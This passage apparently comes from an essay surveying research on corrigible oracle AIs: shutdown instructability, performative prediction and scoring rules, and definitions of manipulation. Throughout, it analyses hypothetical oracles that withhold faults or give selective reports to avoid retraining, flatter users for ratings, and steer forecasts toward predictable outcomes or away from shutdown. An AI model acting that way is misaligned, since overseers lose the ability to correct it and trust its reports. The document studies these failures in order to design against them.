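Carey and Everitt write that a cautious system that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. That seems too strong for withheld information. Suppose the chance of an old database is only 5%. Running the oracle is now worth 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45, so an overseer who knows nothing more is vigilant if she leaves it on. The oracle can hide the fault every time and still meet all three conditions. If it reported the fault, the average would rise to 0.95, and she would switch the oracle off one month in twenty. Its silence therefore prevents shutdowns that she would have wanted. Because vigilance depends on what the person knows,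 a system can satisfy the definition while keeping her ignorant, provided things go well enough on average.

Under a stricter definition, we could judge her decision by what she would know if the oracle answered her questions fully, which would catch the hidden fault. But we would also have to decide which questions she should have asked, since an overseer who has never heard of the database won't ask about it.

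An oracle may also withhold information because it knows more than its overseers. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on when people should intervene in an AI agent's decisions, cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. Suppose an oracle has good evidence that a new drug is safe, but its overseers wrongly suspect that it has misread the trials. An agent might ignore their shutdown command for the patients' sake. An oracle with a direct off switch can't, but it could leave out a weakness in the trials that would strengthen their suspicion. If it gives them all the evidence, they may still switch it off by mistake, which vigilance permits because it allows more shutdowns than necessary.

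### Indispensability

Caution can fail even when the overseer knows everything. Suppose a hospital has used a dosing oracle for two years. The staff once looked up doses in printed tables, but the hospital has thrown the tables away and newer nurses never learned to use them. Then the oracle's accuracy drops. Relative to the neutral level, running it now has a value of −5 a day, and switching it off would have a value of −20. The overseer sees both figures and leaves it on. She is vigilant, because continuing is not worse than shutdown, and the switch works. Only caution fails, because shutdown is worse than neutral. The oracle still counts as non-obstructive for her as she is, because −5 is better than −20.

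The hospital came to depend on the oracle without being manipulated, because its answers were accurate and convenient. A rule against manipulating users would therefore not have prevented the problem. A rule against influencing them at all would have, but only by making the oracle useless. An oracle could still make the dependence worse, for instance by always giving a dose without the calculation behind it, so that nobody learned how to work it out.

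For the same reason, caution depends heavily on the people around an oracle. If the hospital keeps the printed tables and its staff practise using them, the harm from a shutdown might fall close to 0, even if the oracle's answers stay the same. By this measure, an oracle can become easier or harder to correct without changing at all.

Much also depends on where the neutral level is set. Carey and Everitt point out that anyone can shift the scale so that 0 represents the level they require. If the hospital sets 0 at how well it managed before it had an oracle, caution requires that it be able to return to that standard if the oracle is shut down. If it sets 0 at the lowest standard of care the law allows, it can depend heavily on the oracle. Because the condition uses an average, it would also allow a shutdown that was harmless on most days but dangerous during an epidemic.

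### Influence that the definition permits

Carey and Everitt compare their definition with the four conditions from 2015. Obedience covers assistance with shutdown. It also requires that the request take effect, which corresponds to keeping safety measures working, and that subagents stop, which corresponds to preserving correction in new systems. The ban on manipulation is harder to match. A shutdown-instructable system may still influence a person's mood, preferences, or instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to make keeping it running worthwhile. Their example is a system that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. Such a system could even manipulate people into being vigilant.

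An oracle could do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose it gives a pharmacist excellent advice on drug interactions but gradually makes her distrust her colleagues. If the advice does more good than the distrust does harm, a vigilant overseer need not switch the oracle off. The oracle would then meet all three conditions even though it had broken a rule against influencing users. The reduction is therefore stricter than shutdown instructability on influence but weaker on faults and dependence, so neither can simply replace the other.

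The permitted influence may later make the system harder to correct. An oracle that persuades its overseers to buy it more computers has not affected today's shutdown decision. But if other departments start to use the extra capacity, shutdown will be more disruptive next year, and caution may fail then. The model can represent this effect because the earlier persuasion counts as part of the first decision when the model is applied to next year's shutdown, but a test today would miss it.

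Some of the mismatch arises because Carey and Everitt define control by behaviour and its results, whereas the 2015 conditions forbid attempts to manipulate. They see their approach as an advantage because a tester can check behaviour without looking inside the system or assuming anything about its design. But an innocent answer can then count against an oracle. Thorstad requires only that a system not *try* to prevent shutdown requests. If an oracle honestly reported a fault in technical language and a tired overseer misread it, the oracle would meet Thorstad's requirement but fail to ensure vigilance. The result matters more to an overseer who has to switch off a faulty oracle, but someone who wants to know whether the oracle is working against her also needs to know about its aims.

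### The need to know what people value

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that chooses the most rewarding policy among those that meet the three conditions. If any policy meets them, the algorithm returns a shutdown-instructable one. However, the definitions of vigilance and caution both contain U, the person's true utility function, so the algorithm needs U as an input. A system that had U could simply maximise it, and would have much less need of instructions. Corrigibility is also supposed to protect people when a system's estimate of their values is wrong. Carey and Everitt accept that an algorithm that requires the person's utility function would not be a satisfactory solution.

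Obedience doesn't depend on human values. It requires only a concept of shutdown, though even that can be complicated for a system that runs an electricity network or has passed its work to other agents. An off switch therefore gives an oracle's designers obedience, but they still have to meet the other two conditions, which do depend on human values.

Methods that avoid this need could still come close. For vigilance, Carey and Everitt suggest having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, training a system to explain the consequences of its plans, and inspecting a system's internals to detect lies. The advisers would be much like oracles, so the overseers would have to judge their answers too. That may be easier if the advisers have opposing goals and each has a reason to expose the other's omissions. But two advisers with the same blind spot would both miss the old drug database.

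Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short, because the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1. Tests can only show that overseers made the right decisions in the situations tested. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask when good behaviour in one setting carries over to a similar one. For models that share certain features with language models, they prove a limit on how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as the setting changes. But their definition allows a system to influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. They note that the definition includes neither obedience nor vigilance. Their result therefore does not assure that an overseer who was vigilant in testing will stay vigilant after the oracle is deployed.

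To make a system cautious, Carey and Everitt point to methods that favour actions with small or reversible effects. These methods suit an agent that might do damage in a single action, but a hospital's dependence on an oracle builds up over thousands of answers, each of which looks harmless and easy to reverse. The hospital would probably learn more about this dependence by switching the oracle off for a day each month and seeing how well its staff manage.

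## Predictions that change what they predict

An oracle that changed nobody's beliefs or plans would be useless, so the reduction can't forbid all influence. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) even treats influence as the purpose of an oracle, because people consult one to be informed, and therefore influenced.

When an outcome depends on what people believe, predicting it can change its probability. Researchers call this a *performative prediction*. A rain forecast is not performative, because it leads people to take umbrellas but doesn't affect the rain. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give the example of a trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction.

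### Reaction functions and self-consistent answers

Suppose an oracle announces that an event has probability p. Let the *reaction function* f(p) be the probability of the event once people have read the announcement and reacted to it. This function is flat for rain, because the announcement doesn't change the chance of rain, but it slopes upwards for a share price.

An answer p is *self-consistent* if p = f(p), meaning it is still correct after everyone has reacted to it. If an oracle announces 0.5 and f(0.5) is 0.8, it has misinformed its readers, even if 0.5 was right before they read it.

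If f has no jumps, at least one self-consistent answer exists. The actual probability can't be below 0 when the oracle announces 0, and it can't be above 1 when the oracle announces 1. A continuous curve between those ends must meet the line where the announced and actual probabilities are equal. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) and Simon (1954) used a more general form of this argument to answer economists and philosophers who doubted that a public prediction of a social event could be correct. Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 and gave it its present name.

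When f does jump, there may be no self-consistent answer. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any risk the oracle announces for such a patient will be wrong. If it announces 70% or less, the patient gets no extra care and the risk is 90%. If it announces more than 70%, the patient gets extra care and the risk is 20%.

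A question can also have several self-consistent answers, and then somebody or something has to choose between them.

### The founder's question

In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which affects how hard everyone works and how much money the startup receives, so both confident and bleak answers partly fulfil themselves. Announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that answer correct. The answer 0.8 is unstable, because announcing a slightly lower number would make the true chance lower than that number. But her question gives no basis for choosing among the three answers.

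Perhaps the oracle could choose the most accurate answer. A common measure of accuracy is squared error: the oracle announces p, and its penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. If the actual probability is q, the expected penalty works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part measures how wrong the announcement is. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and even a perfect forecaster incurs it. At a self-consistent answer, p equals q, so the first part is zero and the expected penalty is p(1 − p). The founder's three answers have expected penalties of 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09.

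Accuracy therefore rules out 0.8 but leaves a tie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the oracle can choose between a startup that will probably fail and one that will probably succeed. If the lowest self-consistent answer were 0.05 instead of 0.1, its expected penalty would be 0.0475, about half the penalty for 0.9. An oracle that minimises its penalty would then predict failure, only because the founder's failure is easier to predict than her success.

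An earlier section distinguished oracles with a stake in future events from oracles without one. This example shows that a reward for accuracy can create such a stake, even if the designers gave the oracle no other goal. The oracle is steering the founder if it announces 0.05 because that answer leads to a more predictable world.

### Why accuracy scores favour extreme outcomes

Squared error is one of many *proper scoring rules*, which reward forecasts in a way that makes it best to report one's true estimate, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. (A rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse.) Another is the logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models.

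Under any strictly proper rule, the score an honest forecaster expects is a strictly convex function of the event's probability. Its graph between any two points lies below the straight line joining them, so a probability between two others scores worse than at least one of them. The best-scoring self-consistent answer is therefore always the lowest or the highest. The founder's three answers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so no strictly proper rule can make 0.8 the best.

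Developers can influence which of the two wins. Suppose they keep the squared-error penalty but add one point whenever the startup succeeds. The rule is still proper, because the bonus doesn't depend on what the oracle announces. But the expected scores of the three answers are now 0.01, 0.64 and 0.81, so the oracle will predict success. This might work for one founder, but for questions in general, the developers would have to specify which outcomes are good for people. Rubi and Johannes point out that this brings back the alignment problem that oracles were supposed to avoid.

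So far the oracle has chosen only among self-consistent answers, but a score does not confine it to those. In Heitzig's numerical version of the example, announcing 0 leaves the startup with a 5% chance and announcing 1 gives it a 95% chance. Neither announcement is correct, yet both score better than any correct one:

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
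| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The oracle loses a little accuracy by exaggerating, but it gains more because the exaggeration makes the outcome more predictable.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this is the normal case. For every strictly proper rule, they construct a situation with exactly one self-consistent answer in which some other answer scores better. They also prove that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent, excluding forecasts that give some outcome zero probability. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation in a narrower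 model of yes-or-no questions. That model also includes audits, and Chan gives a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation within it.

The size of the error depends on how strongly people react to the announcement. Suppose a second founder's chance of success rises by only one percentage point for every four-point increase in the announced probability, and the only self-consistent answer is 0.7. Announcing 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21. Announcing 0.8 raises her actual chance to 0.725 and lowers the expected penalty to 0.205. For squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the gap between the announced and actual probabilities is at most the steepest slope of the reaction function times the announcement's distance from 0.5. Here that limit is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which equals the actual gap of 0.8 − 0.725. An oracle with little influence therefore has little incentive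 to exaggerate, and the incentive grows as people trust it more.

A better scoring rule could partly solve the problem for yes-or-no questions. If the steepness of the reaction function has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that keeps the gap as small as anyone likes. But such a rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, which they compare to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. An AI trained this way might be much worse at forecasts near 1/2. The rule would still favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent answer, so the first founder's oracle, though nearly honest, would still be choosing her future.

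Even this partial solution fails when there are three or more possible outcomes, because no proper scoring rule can push the error below a level that grows with the oracle's influence. To see how large errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random reaction functions for questions with five possible outcomes and solved 948 of them. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. The functions were simple linear ones and did not model real readers, so the figure is only a rough guide.

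Even a perfectly honest oracle can make an accurate prediction that leads to a bad outcome. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts the probability of a bank run, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, meaning that each would be correct if published. Squared error scores 10% and 90% equally, although the bank would much prefer 10%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a prediction can match the resulting probabilities perfectly and still score arbitrarily badly. Self-consistency makes an answer reliable but doesn't show whether the oracle should have given it.

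An oracle won't necessarily steer. It can exploit its own influence only if it takes that influence into account, and ordinary training on past data does not directly reward doing so. Hudson lists several ways an oracle could come to steer anyway. A model might learn to search for answers with high expected scores. Developers or the market might keep the models that do best after deployment. Or a model trained only on past data might later pursue accuracy in a setting where its forecasts affect the results.

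### Forecasts conditional on what the reader does

A prediction usually affects an event because someone reads it and acts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from Covid-19. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a surge in cases is above one half, and distancing always prevents the surge. A forecast above one half then prevents the surge it predicts, while a lower one allows the surge to happen, so no single number is correct. One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible action.

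The oracle can instead give two probabilities for a surge, 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Both are correct whatever officials decide, and officials can see from them that they should impose distancing. Climate scientists already work this way when they forecast temperatures under several scenarios for future pollution.

This works only if the forecast affects the event through the listed actions alone. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which things affect which, and not how, this condition is what guarantees that a correct forecast exists. They admit that the condition may be hard to justify in practice. The founder could ask for two forecasts, one for the case where her investors put in more money and one for the case where they don't. If poor forecasts also make her engineers look for other jobs, the forecasts are performative again. In Hudson's more everyday example,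 a diner asks how much he would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't list the dishes. By predicting a poor meal, the oracle could lead him to order something cheap, which he then doesn't enjoy.

Even with a complete list of actions, the oracle may be able to influence which action people choose. Suppose the overseers of a hospital's dosing oracle ask it how likely the hospital is to meet next month's safety target if they keep the oracle running, and how likely if they switch it off. They will choose the option with the higher forecast. The true probabilities are 25% if they keep it running and 50% if they switch it off. If the oracle reports both honestly, they switch it off, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If it instead falsely reports 20% for switching it off, they keep it running, so the false forecast is never tested. The 25% forecast is correct, and its expected squared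 error is only about 0.19.

The numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010), which Boeken and colleagues adapt. Applied to shutdown, the example shows how an oracle could keep itself running without valuing its own survival, as long as someone would still score its forecast after a shutdown. It would avoid shutdown because, in this case, shutdown is the less predictable option. With other numbers, the same incentive could make it encourage a shutdown that the hospital did not need.

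Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule avoids this problem in general, and they offer two repairs. One is to reward the oracle for how well things turn out for the reader, plus a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be too small for a worse action to give the oracle a higher reward than a better one, so the designers need to know the smallest difference in value between any two actions. They also need the reader's utility function, the same difficulty that Carey and Everitt's algorithm had.

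The other repair is to estimate how uncertain the event was and subtract that part from the penalty. For squared error, this leaves only (p − q)², which is zero for any correct forecast, however unpredictable the event. The overseers in the example could then get an honest answer, because the oracle would gain nothing by leading them to the more predictable option. But estimating the uncertainty requires at least two outcomes for every action that people take. A hospital could collect these from many similar patients, but a startup succeeds or fails only once. And if the first founder asked her original question, the repaired penalty would be zero for 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so it still wouldn't determine which of them the oracle gives.

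### Competing predictors

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors for conditional forecasts and score each one against the others. With two predictors, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. If both are honest, both score zero, whichever action people choose. A predictor no longer gains by steering people towards a more predictable action, because doing so raises the other's accuracy just as much.

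In the intensive care unit example, a single predictor that gives conditional forecasts can lower its expected penalty by giving a false forecast about extra care. If the doctors give extra care, the patient's risk of death is 20% and the predictor's expected penalty is 0.16. If they withhold it, the risk is 90% and the expected penalty is 0.09. So the predictor does best by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The doctors then withhold it, and the patient probably dies.

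Now suppose two predictors both forecast a 95% risk with extra care. The doctors compare the options using the lower of the two risk forecasts for each. If one predictor switches to the true figure of 20%, the doctors give the care. The accurate predictor's expected penalty is 0.16 and the other's is about 0.72, so the accurate one gains about 0.56 points at the other's expense. A predictor would also lose by being too optimistic. If it forecast a 10% risk without extra care, the doctors would withhold the care, and it would lose to a predictor that had forecast 90%.

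Hudson proves that if the predictors know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium people choose the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. An equilibrium here is a situation in which no predictor can do better by changing only its own forecasts. A second theorem shows that among rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve this, so honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. The method also works for long lists of actions, because people can compare half of the list with the other half, keep the better half and repeat.

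In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models in a way that rewarded them for influencing the choice of action. Models trained on ordinary accuracy learned to push people towards predictable actions, so they became very accurate about the actions people chose but less accurate about actions in general. The benefit to the people choosing stopped growing under this training but kept rising with zero-sum scoring. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it, and one version did so faster than removing the incentive to manipulate.

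Competition requires more than a second set of forecasts. The proofs assume that all the predictors have the same information, although competition still worked in one version of the experiment where their information differed slightly. Forecasts for actions that nobody takes may still be wrong, unless people are willing to sometimes choose at random. That matters to overseers who want to know what would have happened after a shutdown they decided against. Competition also removes only the incentives that come from the score. If both predictors were copies of a model that had another reason to keep running, they might both exaggerate the dangers of shutdown, each giving up a chance to outscore the other.

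### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that the oracle will influence its readers and tries to keep it from choosing how. In Heitzig's design, the oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of picking one, and a rule that the designers fix in advance determines the whole set. Another approach avoids the choice by asking the oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer, which Heitzig considers the wrong question because somebody will read it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes settling the choice by explicit, audited criteria.

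The rule has to account for how readers use a set of probabilities. Someone who hears "0.3 or 0.4" may act on 0.3 alone, and the answer gives her no reason not to. Heitzig therefore requires that whatever part of the set a reader adopts, the resulting probability is in the set, and that every probability in the set results from adopting some part of it. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets both conditions, which it can build up as follows.

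1. Estimate the probability of the event if the oracle gives no answer. This baseline is the first member of the set.
2. List every part of the current set that a reader could adopt, including the whole set and nothing at all. For each part, estimate the probability of the event if the oracle had announced exactly that.
3. Add these probabilities to the set. A larger set has more parts, so the set can grow but never shrink.
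4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing new appears. If the values get closer and closer to a limit, include the limit too.
5. Announce the finished set.

In the founder's case, Heitzig takes the baseline to be 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would discourage people slightly and lower her chance to about 0.31, so 0.31 is added to the set. Announcing 0.31 would lower it to about 0.23, and announcing both numbers would lead to about 0.27. The values continue down towards 0.1. The finished set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. Because this set is awkward to report to a founder, Heitzig also gives a version that reports only intervals, which here answers "between 0.10 and 0.40".

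A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest set of this kind always exists, and Heitzig shows that it is never empty. If the question is not performative, the set contains a single number, the ordinary forecast. The rule gives the oracle no opportunity to favor one future over another. It also treats success and failure alike, so if the founder had asked for her chance of failing, the answer would have been 0.60 to 0.90.

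The oracle still has a large influence on the founder. In the example, she reacts to the middle of the range, and a wider range pulls her chance of success back towards the baseline. By that formula, hearing "between 0.10 and 0.40" nearly halves her chance, from 40% if she had never asked to about 22%. This happens even though the answer is correct, since 22% lies in the range, and the oracle did not choose it for its effect.

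The range also leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, even though either would come true if announced. The procedure starts from a baseline of 0.4, and the values drift down from there, so they never reach these optimistic answers. Heitzig offers a variant that starts with the baseline and all the self-consistent answers together. It reports "between 0.10 and 0.90", which is much less informative but leaves the founder with about a 41% chance. The designers' choice of variant therefore still affects the founder, but they make it before they know what she will ask, and other people can inspect it.

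The method also needs an estimate of how people would react to each announcement the oracle might make, but the oracle makes only one. The outcome can test the estimate for that announcement but not the others, and Heitzig leaves open how to get those right. If the estimates consistently exaggerated how badly people take bad news, the rule would give a gloomier answer, and the founder would have no way of telling.

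## Which influence a corrigible oracle must avoid

A rule for useful oracles has to say which kinds of influence it forbids. The forbidden kind is usually called manipulation, but that word has no generally accepted definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions and finds that they combine four recurring elements in different ways: the system has an incentive to influence people, it intends to influence them, it hides what it is doing, or it harms them.

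Three invented cases help to show what each definition would mean for an oracle.

- *The warning.* A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. The oracle correctly answers that the combination raises her risk of serious bleeding, so she decides against it.
- *The selective report.* The overseer of a hospital's dosing oracle plans to retrain it on Monday, and asks it how well it is working. It answers that its overall accuracy has reached 98% and that complaints have halved. Both statements are true, but it leaves out that its error rate for children has doubled. She postpones the retraining.
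- *The flattery.* A man asks for an opinion of his short story, which is mediocre. The oracle calls it brilliant, and he rates the answer five stars.

A good rule would allow the warning and forbid the selective report and the flattery. The man has no direct power over the oracle, but if the company uses ratings to decide which version to keep, each rating is a small correction, and flattery makes it less informative.

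The cases leave open why the oracle chose its words. It might have given the selective report to avoid retraining, or because it had learned to put headline figures first. The overseer is equally misinformed, but several of the definitions would treat the two reasons differently.

### The size of the effect

Armstrong has suggested a way to estimate how manipulative a forecast could be. The oracle makes the forecast twice, once assuming people will read it and once assuming someone will erase it first. The gap between the two forecasts shows how much difference reading it makes. For the founder in the previous section, who heard the oracle's range, the gap was about 18 percentage points.

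The same comparison works for other answers if we forecast what the reader will do. Suppose the warning lowers the patient's chance of taking ibuprofen from 90% to 5%, a gap of 85 points, and the selective report lowers the overseer's chance of retraining the oracle on Monday from 80% to 20%, a gap of 60. We have to compare the flattery with an honest review, because a man who sees no answer has nothing to rate. The flattery might raise the chance that he gives five stars from 30% to 70%, a gap of 40.

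By this measure, the warning is the worst of the three, and any limit low enough to forbid the flattery would also forbid the warning. A limit would also miss small effects that add up. If an oracle makes each of a million readers one percentage point more likely to buy a certain drug, it changes about 10,000 purchases without having a large effect on anyone. The measure is more useful for finding answers that deserve a closer look, which overseers could then review.

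We could instead ask whether the answer left the reader worse off. Carroll and colleagues quote Richens and colleagues, who define an action as harming a person if she would have been better off overall without it. The warning passes this test. The selective report fails if the retraining was urgent, unless the overseer would have postponed it anyway. The flattery passes if the man enjoys the compliment and nothing else comes of it.

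A harm test also permits manipulation for a person's own good. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donor forms, where changing the default greatly increases registrations because people seldom change it back. This may be beneficial, but one could object that it bypasses people's judgement. The objection is stronger when the person being influenced is an overseer. If an oracle slants its reports because it has correctly worked out that retraining it would hurt patients, the patients benefit, but the overseer no longer decides whether to retrain it.

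### Drawing an incentive

An incentive test checks what the system could gain from influencing people. Researchers often study this with a *causal influence diagram*, such as the following one for the flattery.

1. Draw a square for the system's decision, which here is its answer.
2. Draw a circle for each relevant thing in the world, such as the quality of the review and the man's mood.
3. Draw a diamond for the reward, which here is the man's rating.
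4. Draw an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. The answer affects both the quality of the review and the man's mood, and both of these affect the rating.
5. Follow the arrows from the square to the diamond. The system may have an incentive to control anything on the way.

The man's mood lies on such a route (answer → mood → rating), which can create an *instrumental control incentive*. A system has this incentive over the man's mood if it could change its expected reward by setting his mood separately from its answer. The diagram shows only where such an incentive is possible, and its strength depends on the numbers.

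This test forbids the flattery. It allows the warning if the designers reward the oracle for agreeing with a pharmacology reference, because the patient's decision then has no effect on the reward. If they reward it for patients' health instead, the test forbids the same warning, word for word, because the answer can now affect the reward through her decision. A rule that bans every incentive to influence people would therefore also ban any incentive for an oracle to make its warnings effective.

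The selective report could pass or fail the test. If retraining would reduce the oracle's future rewards, the report fails, because it can change the overseer's beliefs, which affect whether the oracle is retrained and therefore what rewards it gets. If the oracle's training merely favoured short answers with the headline figures first, the overseer's beliefs don't affect anything the oracle gets, so the report passes.

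Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may have an incentive to manipulate people but fail to exploit it because it had too little training or ability. A system may also manipulate people without gaining from it, for instance because it learned to write from human texts that contain manipulation. They still think that training incentives will probably explain much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. Designers therefore have good reason to change those incentives, even if manipulation is poorly defined in terms of them.

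### Objectives that ignore one route

Designers can try to remove a system's incentive to influence something without removing the influence itself. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the world *delicate* if they are hard to write a reward for and deliberate action can easily damage them. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Designers can't easily say which beliefs a system should promote, so they would prefer that it have no reason to promote any.

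Their *path-specific objective* rewards a system for the effects of its action, except those that pass through the delicate thing. To calculate it, the designers choose a default action and estimate what would happen to the delicate thing under it. They then score every action as if the delicate thing had turned out that way.

In their simplest example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by then. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to earn the 10. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will still be on the path whatever it does. Pushing them adds nothing to that calculated reward, so it takes the long path.

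If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable, because the agent adapts to events without causing them. But the method gives the agent no more reason to pull the person out than to push them in.

The same calculation can remove the reward for flattery. Suppose the man's rating adds a score for the review's quality to a score for his mood. An honest review gets 3 for quality and 0 for mood, while a flattering one gets 2 for each, so flattery wins 4 to 3. If the designers score both reviews as if his mood had stayed neutral, the honest one wins 3 to 2.

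This works because a review can be good without pleasing anyone. It is much harder to apply when the delicate thing is the reader's beliefs. The ibuprofen warning helps the patient only by changing what she believes, so if her health is the goal and the designers ignore every effect that passes through her beliefs, the oracle gets no more reward for warning her than for staying silent. An oracle needs either a reward that doesn't depend on readers at all, such as accuracy, or a clean separation between the beliefs it should change and the moods it should leave alone. Carroll and colleagues warn that the boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences is hard to draw in such diagrams.

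In practice, the designers also need to know what would have happened under the default, and over more than one step they generally can't learn this from experiments alone. Farquhar and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate it, including simulating a trusted default policy and assuming that the delicate thing stays as it is.

A test of path-specific objectives used a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users in the simulation become more interested in whatever they see. The service periodically copies its most successful recommenders, which creates an incentive to make users' tastes more predictable. With path-specific objectives, tastes drifted less and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. An accurate recommender shows users their favourite topics more often, which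 strengthens those tastes even if it has no incentive to do so.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate thing is *stable*, meaning that unmotivated side effects are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues think political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people already cope with influences from many directions. But they also imagine a case where the content a person finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them. An oracle could have the same problem if the explanations people found clearest also made them overconfident.

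### Indifference does not make an oracle informative

*Causal indifference* applies this idea to correction. Here, the delicate thing is the overseer's shutdown request. The system plans both for receiving the request and for not receiving it, but treats the likelihood of each as beyond its influence. A system with ordinary utility indifference plans only for the case in which nobody makes the request.

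This difference solves the earlier problem of the construction machines, where the agent left out the function that halts them. Suppose a shutdown scores 0 if the agent has written the function. A causally indifferent agent that weighs the two cases equally scores writing the function at 10 + 0 and leaving it out at 10.1 − 50, so it writes the function. It would not write the function merely to change the chance of a shutdown request.

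Suppose the dosing oracle is causally indifferent to retraining. Continuing is worth 10 to it and retraining is worth nothing, whichever report it gives. An ordinary self-interested oracle would choose the selective report, because that makes retraining less likely. The indifferent oracle scores both reports at 10 + 0, so it has no reason either to mislead the overseer or to inform her. If the full report takes even slightly more effort, the oracle gives the selective one.

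The remaining weakness of causal indifference, according to Carey and Everitt, is that it gives a system no incentive to inform people properly. They can prove that it makes a system shutdown instructable, but only by assuming that the people in charge remain vigilant, which depends on good information. Designers therefore have to reward an oracle separately for informing its overseers. If that reward depends on how the overseers react, the incentive to influence them returns.

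### Intent

Unlike an incentive, which belongs to the situation in which a system learns or acts, an intention belongs to the system itself. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition separates accidental influence from influence that is part of a deliberate pattern. The 2015 ban on attempts to manipulate is also a rule about intention.

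Several researchers have made the idea more precise. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) roughly count an action as intended if three conditions hold.

1. The agent actually performed it.
2. The agent could have done something else.
3. By the agent's own beliefs and goals, no alternative had a higher expected value.

An oracle that gives its best available answer intends that answer in this sense, whether the answer is a warning or a lie. To forbid steering, we also need to know whether the oracle intended the answer's effect. Under Ashton's definition, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

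Suppose the oracle gave the selective report because it foresaw that the overseer would postpone the retraining, and because it benefited from the delay. This looks like a clear case of intent. But if the oracle handles each question separately and never learns whether the retraining took place, it does not meet Ashton's condition about observing the result. That condition seems misplaced here, because an oracle can aim at a result it will never see.

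If the oracle omitted the children's errors only because it prefers short answers, the report would pass any test of intent. Carroll and colleagues cite a broader definition of manipulation from the philosopher Baron, who argues that a person can manipulate others without being aware of an intention to do so, if he has some aim and is reckless about how he achieves it. That definition would cover an oracle that pursues high ratings and happens to get them by flattering people.

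*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) goes further still, suggesting that one could attribute intent to an AI system from the intentions of its designers or users, the purpose of the product, or its foreseeable effects. The last test resembles negligence law, where someone can be at fault for a harm they should have foreseen. Under it, even an innocent selective report would count as intentional, because any competent designer could foresee that a summary without a breakdown by age might hide a danger to children. This test makes good sense for deciding what a company owes its customers, but it doesn't show whether the oracle is working against its overseer, which she needs to know before she trusts its next answer.

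Intent is also hard to measure, because the definitions refer to a system's goals and its picture of the world, which nobody can simply look up in a language model. Kenton and colleagues define agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently, which suggests an indirect test. Testers could vary what the dosing oracle believes about the overseer, so that in one version she cares about overall accuracy and in another she cares about complaints. If the oracle always leads with whichever figure will make her postpone the retraining, it is probably planning around her reaction.

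But some planning of this kind is harmless. A good oracle would tell a doctor that ibuprofen and warfarin interact, and tell a frightened patient the same thing in simpler words. It chooses the simpler words for their effect on the patient, which is to help her understand. A ban on all intended influence would forbid this, so the ban needs to distinguish intending to explain from intending to persuade.

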